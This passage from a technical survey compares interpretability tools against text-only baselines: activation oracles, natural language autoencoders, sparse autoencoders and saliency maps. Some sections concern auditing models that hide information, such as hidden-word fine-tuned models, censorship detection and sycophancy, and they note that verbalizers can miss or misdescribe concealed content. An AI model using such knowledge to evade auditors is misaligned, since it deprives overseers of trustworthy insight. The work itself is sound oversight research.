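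The gain is still small compared with what you can learn by asking the target, since the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly. The oracle therefore does better than an input-only baseline here but much worse than an output-only one. Its advantage would matter only if the target refused to answer or lied.

### Activation oracles on realistic tasks

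Jakkli and colleagues tested the released oracles for Qwen3, mostly the one for the 32-billion-parameter model, on tasks that a safety researcher might care about. In a sample of 77 queries, 49.4% of the answers were too vague to be useful. An answer such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" would fit almost any math problem. Specific answers were often wrong, as when the oracle described a puzzle about melting ice cubes as one about eggs laid by hens.

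In one test, they kept the tokens identical and changed only the text before them. An activation depends on all the earlier text, so the same words can have different activations in different contexts. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, with one problem in each pair missing a fact. For example, the incomplete problem might give a pool's floor area but not its length and width. They picked 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's solutions to the complete problems and inserted each one word for word into the solution to the matching incomplete problem. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

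| Problem | Phrase | Oracle says information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Natural | 59% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |
| Incomplete | Natural | 78% |

When the tokens were the same, the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It identified what was missing at most once. Its answers changed when the words changed, which suggests it was responding to the phrase and hardly to the context. However, the 54 phrases come from only 25 pairs of problems, so they are not independent. Jakkli and colleagues also didn't check, for example with a probe, whether the activations on these neutral phrases contained any information about the missing fact.

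They next asked the oracle why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, using 2,300 places where the model wrote something like "Wait, but let me verify the last step again". The oracle's answer was correct and specific in 230 cases, or 10%. They then removed the cases that a language model could answer correctly from the preceding text alone, which left about 100, or between 4% and 5% of the 2,300. This count leaves out the cases that only the text-only model got right, so it can't show whether the oracle or the text-only model was better overall.

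A follow-up experiment changed the earlier reasoning but kept the tokens whose activations the oracle read identical. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit replaced an algebraic identity with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the other digits. It updated correctly in 8 of 15 cases. Since the tokens were the same, the new information must have come from the activations. But in all eight cases the oracle restated a keyword from just before those tokens, which a reader of the text would also have seen.

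An oracle may also answer without using the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles whether a Chinese model was hiding information about three politically censored topics, with three questions on each. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 cases with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen reading the transcript detected it in 5 of 9. Nine cases are too few to rank the three methods, but activations clearly weren't necessary. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

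The oracle did beat a text reader on some tasks. It chose the right reason for a change of course from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for the reader, but with only 15 questions, the difference was about three answers. It was also better at predicting the next tokens in a model's reasoning (0.38 versus 0.30 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct tokens) and much better at predicting the previous tokens (0.45 versus 0.20). In all three comparisons, the reader saw only the few tokens that the activations came from, such as ". Wait", whereas the activations also carried information from earlier text. Predicting the previous tokens is text inversion, so success at that task is not evidence that the oracle does more than recover text.

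In one successful case, the oracle found something in the activations that was not in the text. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" direction to the target model's activations, weakly enough that its reply looked almost unchanged. A language model reading the reply did not detect the change, but the oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". The researchers inserted this single concept themselves, so the result shows that oracles can detect such a change but not how often they would detect a naturally occurring one.

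### Did these tests underestimate the oracles?

*Building Better Activation Oracles* argues that some of the poor results came from how Jakkli and colleagues used the oracles. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, where the target changes its answer to agree with the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50. Scoring the same oracle by how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

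Accuracy could hide a signal in this way, but that may not explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROC for sycophancy, and theirs was at most 0.60. Their test set had only 20 prompts, which could account for much of the difference. They compared the oracle with a probe that reached 0.77, but they scored the probe on its own training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the oracle missed.

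The number of activations matters too. When *Building Better Activation Oracles* asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 given only the last token's activation and 2.10 given the last 50. With activations from about 20 tokens, it matched Qwen3-8B reading the full text, and with 50 it scored higher. This is a better comparison than the ones with a few decoded tokens, because Qwen3-8B had all the text and about as much knowledge as the target model. However, the oracle had extensive training, while Qwen3-8B was only prompted.

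An even comparison would require training the reader too. The researchers tried this once, early in the project, by training a text-only model on the same objective with all the context up to that point. It performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider the run strong evidence, but it is the closest match to the oracle among these baselines. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (Bai, 2026) reports a similar result for predicting the content of stories before a model writes them. Models trained to predict their own stories from the prompt did about as well as activation oracles trained on the same task, or better.

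*Building Better Activation Oracles* also introduces AObench, a set of tests designed to be hard to pass by text inversion. One uses the same principle as the test with neutral phrases. It gives the oracle activations for identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether the answers differ in meaningful ways. The paper's improved oracle did much better on this test than the original. Across all of AObench, the improvements raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The largest gain came from new training questions, which a language model wrote to be hard to answer from the preceding text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

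An oracle that passes the identical-token test is decoding more than the tokens whose activations it reads, but it may still be recovering earlier text, as in the multiplication example. A test that rules this out must keep the whole text the same and change the model.

### The same text with different weights

To make hidden-word models, researchers fine-tune copies of a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, using a different word for each copy. If every copy reads the same prompt, no one can tell from the prompt which word a copy was trained to hint at.

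Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied this test to four open models with released NLAs. They fine-tuned three copies of each model, one to hide "moon", one to hide "ship" and one to hide "snow", and applied the NLAs without retraining them. No prompt contained any of these words. Where the transcript was the same for all copies of a model, the descriptions named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

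Text inversion can't explain why the answers differed between the three copies of the model, because the text was the same. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain it either, because the verbalizer was also the same. This is the clearest evidence in this section that verbalizers can convey privileged information, but it may be an unusually easy case. Jakkli and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations strongly in a consistent direction, much as steering does. Something a model learned during ordinary training could affect its activations much less. The result also doesn't show whether such descriptions help someone audit a model, because the auditor could also try questioning it.

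A verbalizer can also fail to report a word that is present in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained activation oracles on hidden-word versions of Qwen3-8B, expecting each oracle to specialize in its own model. On the models that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word.

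Some of the prompts in these averages asked for hints, which a text reader could also have used to guess the word. But all the oracles were given the same prompts, so this can't explain why the supposed specialists did worst. Probes could still detect the word inside the specialist oracles, so they had received it but left it out of their answers. They may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout their training and never helped to answer a question. An auditor therefore can't take an oracle's failure to report something as evidence that a model isn't hiding anything.

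### When descriptions beat the text

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reported that Qwen3-8B classified texts more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the texts themselves. The model had to identify a blogger's age group from a post, an old book's historical period from an excerpt, or a writer's native language, out of nine, from an English essay. The researchers removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer, then gave Qwen either the text or natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question.

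This result is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found, and it meets their condition that the reader and the target should have similar knowledge. Bazzani and Mossing interpret it as latent knowledge, meaning information the model uses to predict text but can't or won't report. That is plausible, since the style of a text gives clues about what will come next, while chat training does little to encourage a model to talk about an author's age.

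However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with the descriptions. The descriptions gave Qwen more information it could use, but nothing that a stronger model couldn't get from the text.

The NLA also had two advantages over Qwen's own reading. Qwen received between 32 and 64 descriptions of each text, so much more computation went into the descriptions than into a single reading. The NLA's early training also used descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 of the features most useful for predicting the next token, so its verbalizer may have learned from Sonnet which features of a text are worth mentioning. A fairer baseline would be to train another copy of Qwen to write the same kind of descriptions from the text, then give Qwen the same number of them. If these worked as well, the benefit would come from the training and extra computation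 rather than from access to activations.

### Why good reconstructions can still mislead

The reconstruction score doesn't show how much a description reveals about a model, partly because the input text alone can also produce a high score. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It explained 0.64 of the variance in the activations, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that described the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. That NLA's descriptions also copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA.

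Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that a description succeeds in training if it contains enough information to pick out the right activation, even if it doesn't correctly explain what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a version of this. If a verbalizer consistently swapped the words "safe" and "dangerous", and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstruction score would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead anyone who read them.

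The penalty for drifting from the initial writing style makes such a code less likely, but descriptions still contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they usually get the theme right even when the specifics are wrong. For example, a description might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. More training doesn't necessarily make descriptions more accurate. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that standard NLA training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also added more unsupported details. In Bazzani and Mossing's study, performance on historical period improved early in training, then declined while the reconstruction score kept rising. When Bai had a language model extract predictions about upcoming stories from NLA descriptions, 39%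 of the predictions were wrong.

Denamganaï measured how much these errors matter to someone checking a claim. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote short true statements about it, along with false versions that changed one or two details. A judge then tried to pick out the true statement using either the transcript or an NLA's description of one activation near the end. To correct for clues in the statements themselves, Denamganaï also ran the judge with evidence from the wrong conversation, which is a null control, and computed

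gain = (score − control score) / (1 − control score)

Here the score is the chance that the judge ranks the true statement above a false one. If the score is 0.615 with the right evidence and 0.56 with the wrong evidence, the right evidence adds 0.055 out of a possible 0.44, or about 12%.

The judge's gain was between 92% and 100% with the transcript, but with NLA descriptions it was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. An activation oracle's answers gave 19% for Gemma, though Denamganaï asked it only to "Describe this text" and used a layer the oracle hadn't been trained on. The transcript was expected to do better because the statements were about the conversation itself. The descriptions were still good enough to tell one conversation from another, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen, but they lost most of the details that separated true statements from false ones.

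Questions about why a model gave an answer are a better test, because the transcript doesn't settle them. Bazzani and Mossing gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, with a black square marking one option in each. The mark was on the correct option in the first 30 and on a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they reran that question without the mark to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then read an NLA description of the activation at the final mark and estimated whether the mark was the cause. The judge's performance improved early in the NLA's training and then leveled off. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They note that NLAs didn't improve on a transcript-only baseline in a related test of predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's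 behavior.

Denamganaï ran a similar hint test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and also trained a linear probe on the activations. The probe could detect whether the hint had caused the answer, so the activations contained that information, at least in those models. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of what the probe had detected.

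## Do sparse-autoencoder features and their descriptions beat simple baselines?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns by rebuilding activations from a long list of feature values, rather than from a description as a natural language autoencoder does. SAE features have usually done no better than a word counter, a prompted language model or an ordinary probe at detecting a concept the researcher has already chosen. They have a better record at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, although few studies have compared them with text-only methods for finding such concepts.

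The evidence comes from comparisons with text-only classifiers, with ordinary probes on the same activations, and with null controls that replace the target model's weights or parts of the SAE with random numbers. Only the text-only classifiers are input-only baselines. An ordinary probe also reads the model's internals, so comparing against one shows only whether the SAE was needed.

### Training an SAE and describing its features

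For an activation x, an SAE computes a list of feature values z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, so the reconstruction is a sum of the active features' directions plus a fixed offset. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Some newer SAEs instead keep only the largest values. An SAE usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one concept, on the theory that a network stores more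 concepts than it has dimensions and uses only a few at a time.

Training produces features without descriptions, so Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated a feature most strongly, asked what the texts had in common, and used its answer as the description. A separate GPT-4o-mini then read the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The description score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing gives 0.5.

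Researchers still rely on this score. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a version with 20 texts per neuron to argue that its sparse model is easier to interpret than ordinary dense models (0.866 versus 0.565 to 0.667). It also cites earlier work in which such scores agreed closely with human judgments.

The score measures only how well a description predicts which inputs activate the feature. Suppose a feature activates only on the word "Tuesday." A judge given the description "the word Tuesday" would classify every text correctly, and so would a simple text search. The score would be perfect even if the feature had no effect on the model's output. A high score also suggests that a language model reading the text could replace the feature as a detector, since the judge does roughly that.

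It is easy to mistake a feature that tracks a phrase for one that tracks a concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French translations. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

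### Detecting and steering chosen concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) provide the main comparison with text-only classifiers in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote ordinary responses as negative examples. The test set also had harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. Each trained method had 144 labeled examples per concept.

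They tested SAEs in two ways. One used the feature whose description had supplied the concept, and the other used the labeled examples to find the feature that best separated the two classes. The table gives the average AUROC over two layers of each model.

| Method | What it reads | Uses labeled examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | Activations | Yes | 0.942 |
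| Linear probe | Activations | Yes | 0.940 |
| Prompted language model | Text | No | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen by labels | Activations | Yes | 0.917 |
| Word counts | Text | Yes | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | Activations | No | 0.695 |

The SAE feature chosen by its description did far worse than either text-only method, even though the concepts came from the SAE's own descriptions. Choosing a feature by labels raised the score to 0.917, so the SAE contained useful detectors, but the descriptions often pointed to the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the descriptions, which they say tend to focus on individual tokens and miss broader concepts.

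The near-tie between word counts and the label-chosen feature is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a trained method could do fairly well by detecting which model wrote each one. Wu and colleagues say the word counter exploits statistical biases in the generated text. The probes and the label-chosen feature could have done the same. The prompted language model and the description-chosen feature had no training examples to learn this shortcut from, so the gap between them (0.929 versus 0.695) is the clearest result in the table.

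Wu and colleagues also tested steering, which means making the model bring a concept into its answers. They steered with SAEs by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations. The text-only alternative was a prompt, written by a language model, that asked for the concept. A judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. Prompting averaged 0.894 and the SAE features 0.165. Features chosen using labels were better detectors but scored only 0.157 on steering.

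Part of that gap came from the choice of features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labeled SAE features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. This is an improvement, but LoRA averaged only 0.615 in the original study, well below prompting. The procedure also gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they don't need labeled data.

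### Ordinary probes on the same activations

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether probes work better on SAE features than on raw activations. An SAE can't add information to the activations, but if a few of its features already correspond to the concept being probed, it could make the information easier to use, particularly when labels are scarce or unreliable.

The study used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

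For each task, the researchers tried every available method, chose the one that did best on validation data and then measured its performance on the test set. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. This avoided the unfair advantage SAEs would have had if the researchers had tried many and reported the best test score. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Adding SAE probes didn't help with small training sets or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

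An earlier study found a small advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain it. That study used each SAE feature's highest value across all tokens in a text. It did the same for each number in the raw activations, which works poorly because those numbers have no individual meaning. Using the highest feature values raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat a last-token baseline from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight.

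SAE features helped the researchers notice problems in their datasets. In one task, telling human text from ChatGPT's, a feature that fired mostly on punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end in a period and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe also turned out to respond to punctuation when the researchers ran it over other text. In a grammar dataset, a single feature did much better than the ordinary probe on sentences with wrong labels, but that group leaves out the sentences where the feature does worse. When scored on all the sentences using corrected labels, the two were about equally accurate.

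These comparisons show that the SAE added little to the activations. None of them includes a text-only classifier, so they don't show whether the activations added anything to the text. For the human-versus-ChatGPT task, a rule based only on the last character might have done quite well.

### SAEs on random networks and random SAEs

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a null control similar to those earlier researchers had used for saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then used each feature's description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature.

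For the largest model, description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The trained version had a clearer advantage in smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that the scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer networks.

A second control suggests why random networks can score so well. Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so "dog" no longer had a consistent representation. Description scores fell nearly to chance. The scores therefore depended heavily on each token having a consistent vector, which it has even in a network with random weights, and much less on anything learned in training.

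The features themselves did differ when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. An SAE on a trained model can find something more abstract than words, but the average description score doesn't show it. Heap and colleagues draw the same limited conclusion and don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

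Korznikov and colleagues kept the target model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. One version had fixed, random feature directions. Another had random firing patterns, and training could adjust only each feature's threshold and direction. In a third, the directions started random and training could move them only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting point.

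Their main claim is that these controls matched fully trained SAEs on description scores (0.87 versus 0.90), on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 versus 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 versus 0.72). That is fair for the third version but too strong for the other two. The third version's cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. With fixed random directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. With random firing patterns, only about 30% of features had a description score above 0.7.

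The concept-detection result is more damaging. In one setting, a trained SAE and one with fixed random directions both scored 0.70, and random firing patterns scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any label. This also weakens the *AxBench* result for features chosen by labels, since a good score could come partly from the number of candidates.

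Good reconstruction isn't proof of meaningful features either. Korznikov and colleagues made each artificial activation by adding together a few of 3,200 known directions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as concepts do in real text, SAEs of four designs explained 71% of the variance. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

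### Stricter tests of descriptions

A high-scoring description can be wrong even about which inputs activate a neuron. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined GPT-4's descriptions of individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. They took 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8, which put their neurons in the top 0.6%, and tested whether each neuron was active on everything its description covered and on nothing else.

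On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fit its description, and only 50% of the examples that activated it fit the description. The F1 score was 0.56. Among these neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not predict which descriptions would pass the stricter test. The neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

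Huang and colleagues explain how a description with such errors can still score highly. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The original score used five texts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the five random texts will include one that does only about 0.5% of the time, so the mistake will almost never affect the score.

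Balanced tests like the one Korznikov and colleagues used have a related weakness: they can overstate how well a description picks out a rare feature. Suppose a description scores 0.90, with the same error rate for active and inactive texts, and the feature is active in one of every 1,000 texts. In 100,000 texts, the judge would correctly flag 90 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 9,990 others. Fewer than 1% of the flagged texts would activate the feature.

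The 2023 results are for neurons, which SAEs were meant to improve on. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that its SAE features scored higher than its baselines even when the test used only random text fragments. But all the scores were lower than when the test included strongly activating fragments, so the descriptions fit a feature's strongest activations better than its full range.

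### An accurate description with a different effect

A feature also affects what the model writes, and this effect may be quite different from what activates the feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and promotes the concept of war in the model's output. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two.

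"Competition between businesses" would accurately describe this feature's inputs, and a judge who used it to predict which texts activate the feature would score well. But someone who amplified the feature to make a model discuss business might get text about war instead. The description "war" would predict the effect of amplifying the feature, but a reader who used it to find activating texts might look for accounts of battles and miss the business news.

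Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against both the inputs and the outputs of a feature. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first group produced higher average activation. For outputs, they amplified the feature while the model being studied continued short openings such as "I think". They did the same for two random features, and a judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

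They compared ordinary descriptions, written from activating texts, with two kinds based on the feature's effect. One lists the words that score highest when the feature's direction is multiplied by the model's output weights. The other lists the words that become more likely when the feature is amplified. The ordinary descriptions generally did better on the input test and the effect-based ones on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining all three generally worked best on both tests. The combined descriptions still passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) and 45% to 50% of the time for features in MLP layers.

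The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features, and for another 23% the effect-based one was a broader version of the other. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example, and for 13% they had no clear connection. These figures probably overstate the usual agreement, because the researchers compared descriptions that had passed both tests.

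The output test measures what a feature does in the model more directly than the description score does, but it sets the feature to unusually high values, which may have effects that its normal activity doesn't. The test also lacks a text-only control, in which a language model would read the activating texts and predict which words tend to come next. For texts about business rivalry, those words might well include "war". If descriptions made this way passed the test as often as the effect-based ones, researchers could produce equally successful descriptions without examining the feature's effect on the model.

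### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Detection and steering start with a known concept, and good methods for acting on known concepts already exist. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts without anyone having to name them first. A researcher can select those that predict some outcome, such as how many people click on a headline, and treat their descriptions as hypotheses.

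Poor detection matters less when features are used to suggest hypotheses. Once a feature has suggested that headlines about protests get more clicks, a person or a language model can test this by labeling the headlines directly. Peng and colleagues point out that the activations are no longer needed at that stage. A text-only classifier that matches the feature doesn't undermine the discovery, because the feature was used to suggest what to look for. The relevant baseline is another method of generating hypotheses.

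Movva and colleagues ran that comparison on datasets that included news headlines and speeches in Congress. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modeling or counting short word sequences, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is also a lead author of Peng and colleagues' position paper, so its account of the results isn't independent.

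In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison of methods for finding differences between sets of text. They ran chatbots' responses through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of its SAE features were active. For each chatbot, they looked for features that appeared more often in its responses than in other chatbots' responses to the same prompts. In the text-only baselines, a language model proposed differences between paired responses and then summarized or grouped those differences. A judge checked how often each proposed property occurred.

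The properties found with the SAE differed more in frequency, on average, than those from the text-only baselines. For instance, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than other leading models of the time. The text-only baselines also used two to eight times as many tokens. The frequency measure may favor SAEs somewhat, because their hypotheses were usually narrow, such as asking a clarifying question. The language model proposed broader ones, such as flawed reasoning, which may be harder for a judge to check consistently.

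In another test, Jiang and colleagues hid 10 texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They looked for pairs of SAE features that often occurred together but had unrelated descriptions, and these pairs included the hidden combinations. A language model given all 1,000 texts found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. But it could name at most ten correlations, while the SAE method produced a longer list that a person had to sort through. The researchers mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost model from 2025, so a current model might do better.

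These studies use the SAE to analyze text. Jiang and colleagues compared chatbots using only their written responses, without looking inside the models. The gains are evidence that SAEs can make a search cheaper and more thorough, but not that they provide privileged information about a target model.

Peng and colleagues also cite a discovery about a model's own workings, which Lindsey and colleagues made using a close relative of SAEs. A model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line. Someone reading the first line might also guess "rabbit", so the active feature alone would be weak evidence that the model was planning its rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues got stronger evidence from further experiments, in which they intervened on the model.

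## Do attribution methods beat results made without the model?

In image classification, several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels, although researchers later found flaws in the tests. On the main benchmark for text, attributions did not help predict what a model would answer. Methods that trace outputs to training examples are worse than keyword search at finding text that states a fact, but can be better at finding the examples that change a model's predictions.

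### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's score for a class would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Researchers often display these values as a saliency map, an image whose brightest points mark the highest attributions.

Gradients only measure the effect of small changes, so they can miss important pixels. Suppose a model's score for "cat" is S = min(1, 2a + b), where a and b are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, then 2a + b is 2.5, so the score is 1. A small change to either pixel leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero even though the score depends on those pixels.

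Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a reference input x′, often a black image, and moving in a straight line to the real input x. The attribution for pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where α is the fraction of the path covered so far. In the example, 2a + b equals 2.5α along the path from black, so the score reaches its cap at α = 0.4. Until then the gradient is 2 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, and afterward both are zero. The attributions are therefore 1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. They add up to 1, which is the difference between the model's scores for the real image and the black one.

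The reference input, which papers usually call the "baseline", is a setting of the method, not a control. Choosing a different reference can change the result completely. With a white reference image, the score in this example stays at 1 along the whole path, so both attributions are zero.

### Saliency maps and edge detectors

A saliency map's appearance is poor evidence that it explains the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the maps from some attribution methods looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector is an input-only baseline for images because it doesn't use the network. It can trace the outline of a bird whether or not the network used that outline to answer "bird".

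Adebayo and colleagues also ran two null controls. In the first, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers, block by block from the output down to the input. The gradient maps changed substantially, as did the maps from Grad-CAM, which scores regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it moves backward through the network, seemed not to change at all, but a later correction by the same group said that random weights in the lower layers do distort them. Even so, a fully random network produces a map that looks a lot like the input image.

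The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. The bird was still recognizable in the map after several blocks were randomized, and ranking pixels by the absolute size of their attributions gave an order similar to the original. With signs included, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The formula helps explain the similarity because it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference. With a black reference, the map therefore partly copies the image whatever the gradients are.

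For the second control, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the training set. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation still produced maps that clearly showed the digit. Someone looking only at the maps could easily have thought the network had learned to read digits.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed why guided backpropagation reproduces the image. A convolutional network compares each small patch of an image with many filters, which are small patterns of weights. In a random network, the filters that respond to a patch are those that point in roughly the same direction as the patch. The ordinary gradient adds these filters with random positive and negative coefficients, so they mostly cancel and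 leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive coefficients, so the sum points toward the patch itself. Repeating this for every patch approximately rebuilds the image, no matter which class the researcher asks about.

Nie and colleagues proved this for a random three-layer network with enough filters. About a thousand filters give a close match when each covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colors. The proof doesn't apply directly to trained networks, but the team also found that guided backpropagation maps for VGG-16, a trained classifier, stayed almost the same whichever class they chose.

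### Problems with randomizing the weights

A saliency method can fail the random-weights test because of the images used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A map from a random network may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and a correct map from a trained network would highlight it too.

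They therefore designed tasks for which the maps from trained and random networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The guided backpropagation maps from a random network highlighted both photographs, but those from the trained network highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation thus passed a test it had previously failed, and the ordinary gradient gave the same result. The evidence consists of example images, but it shows that training can affect these maps. This is compatible with the result from Nie and colleagues if the trained network's filters had stopped responding to the irrelevant photograph.

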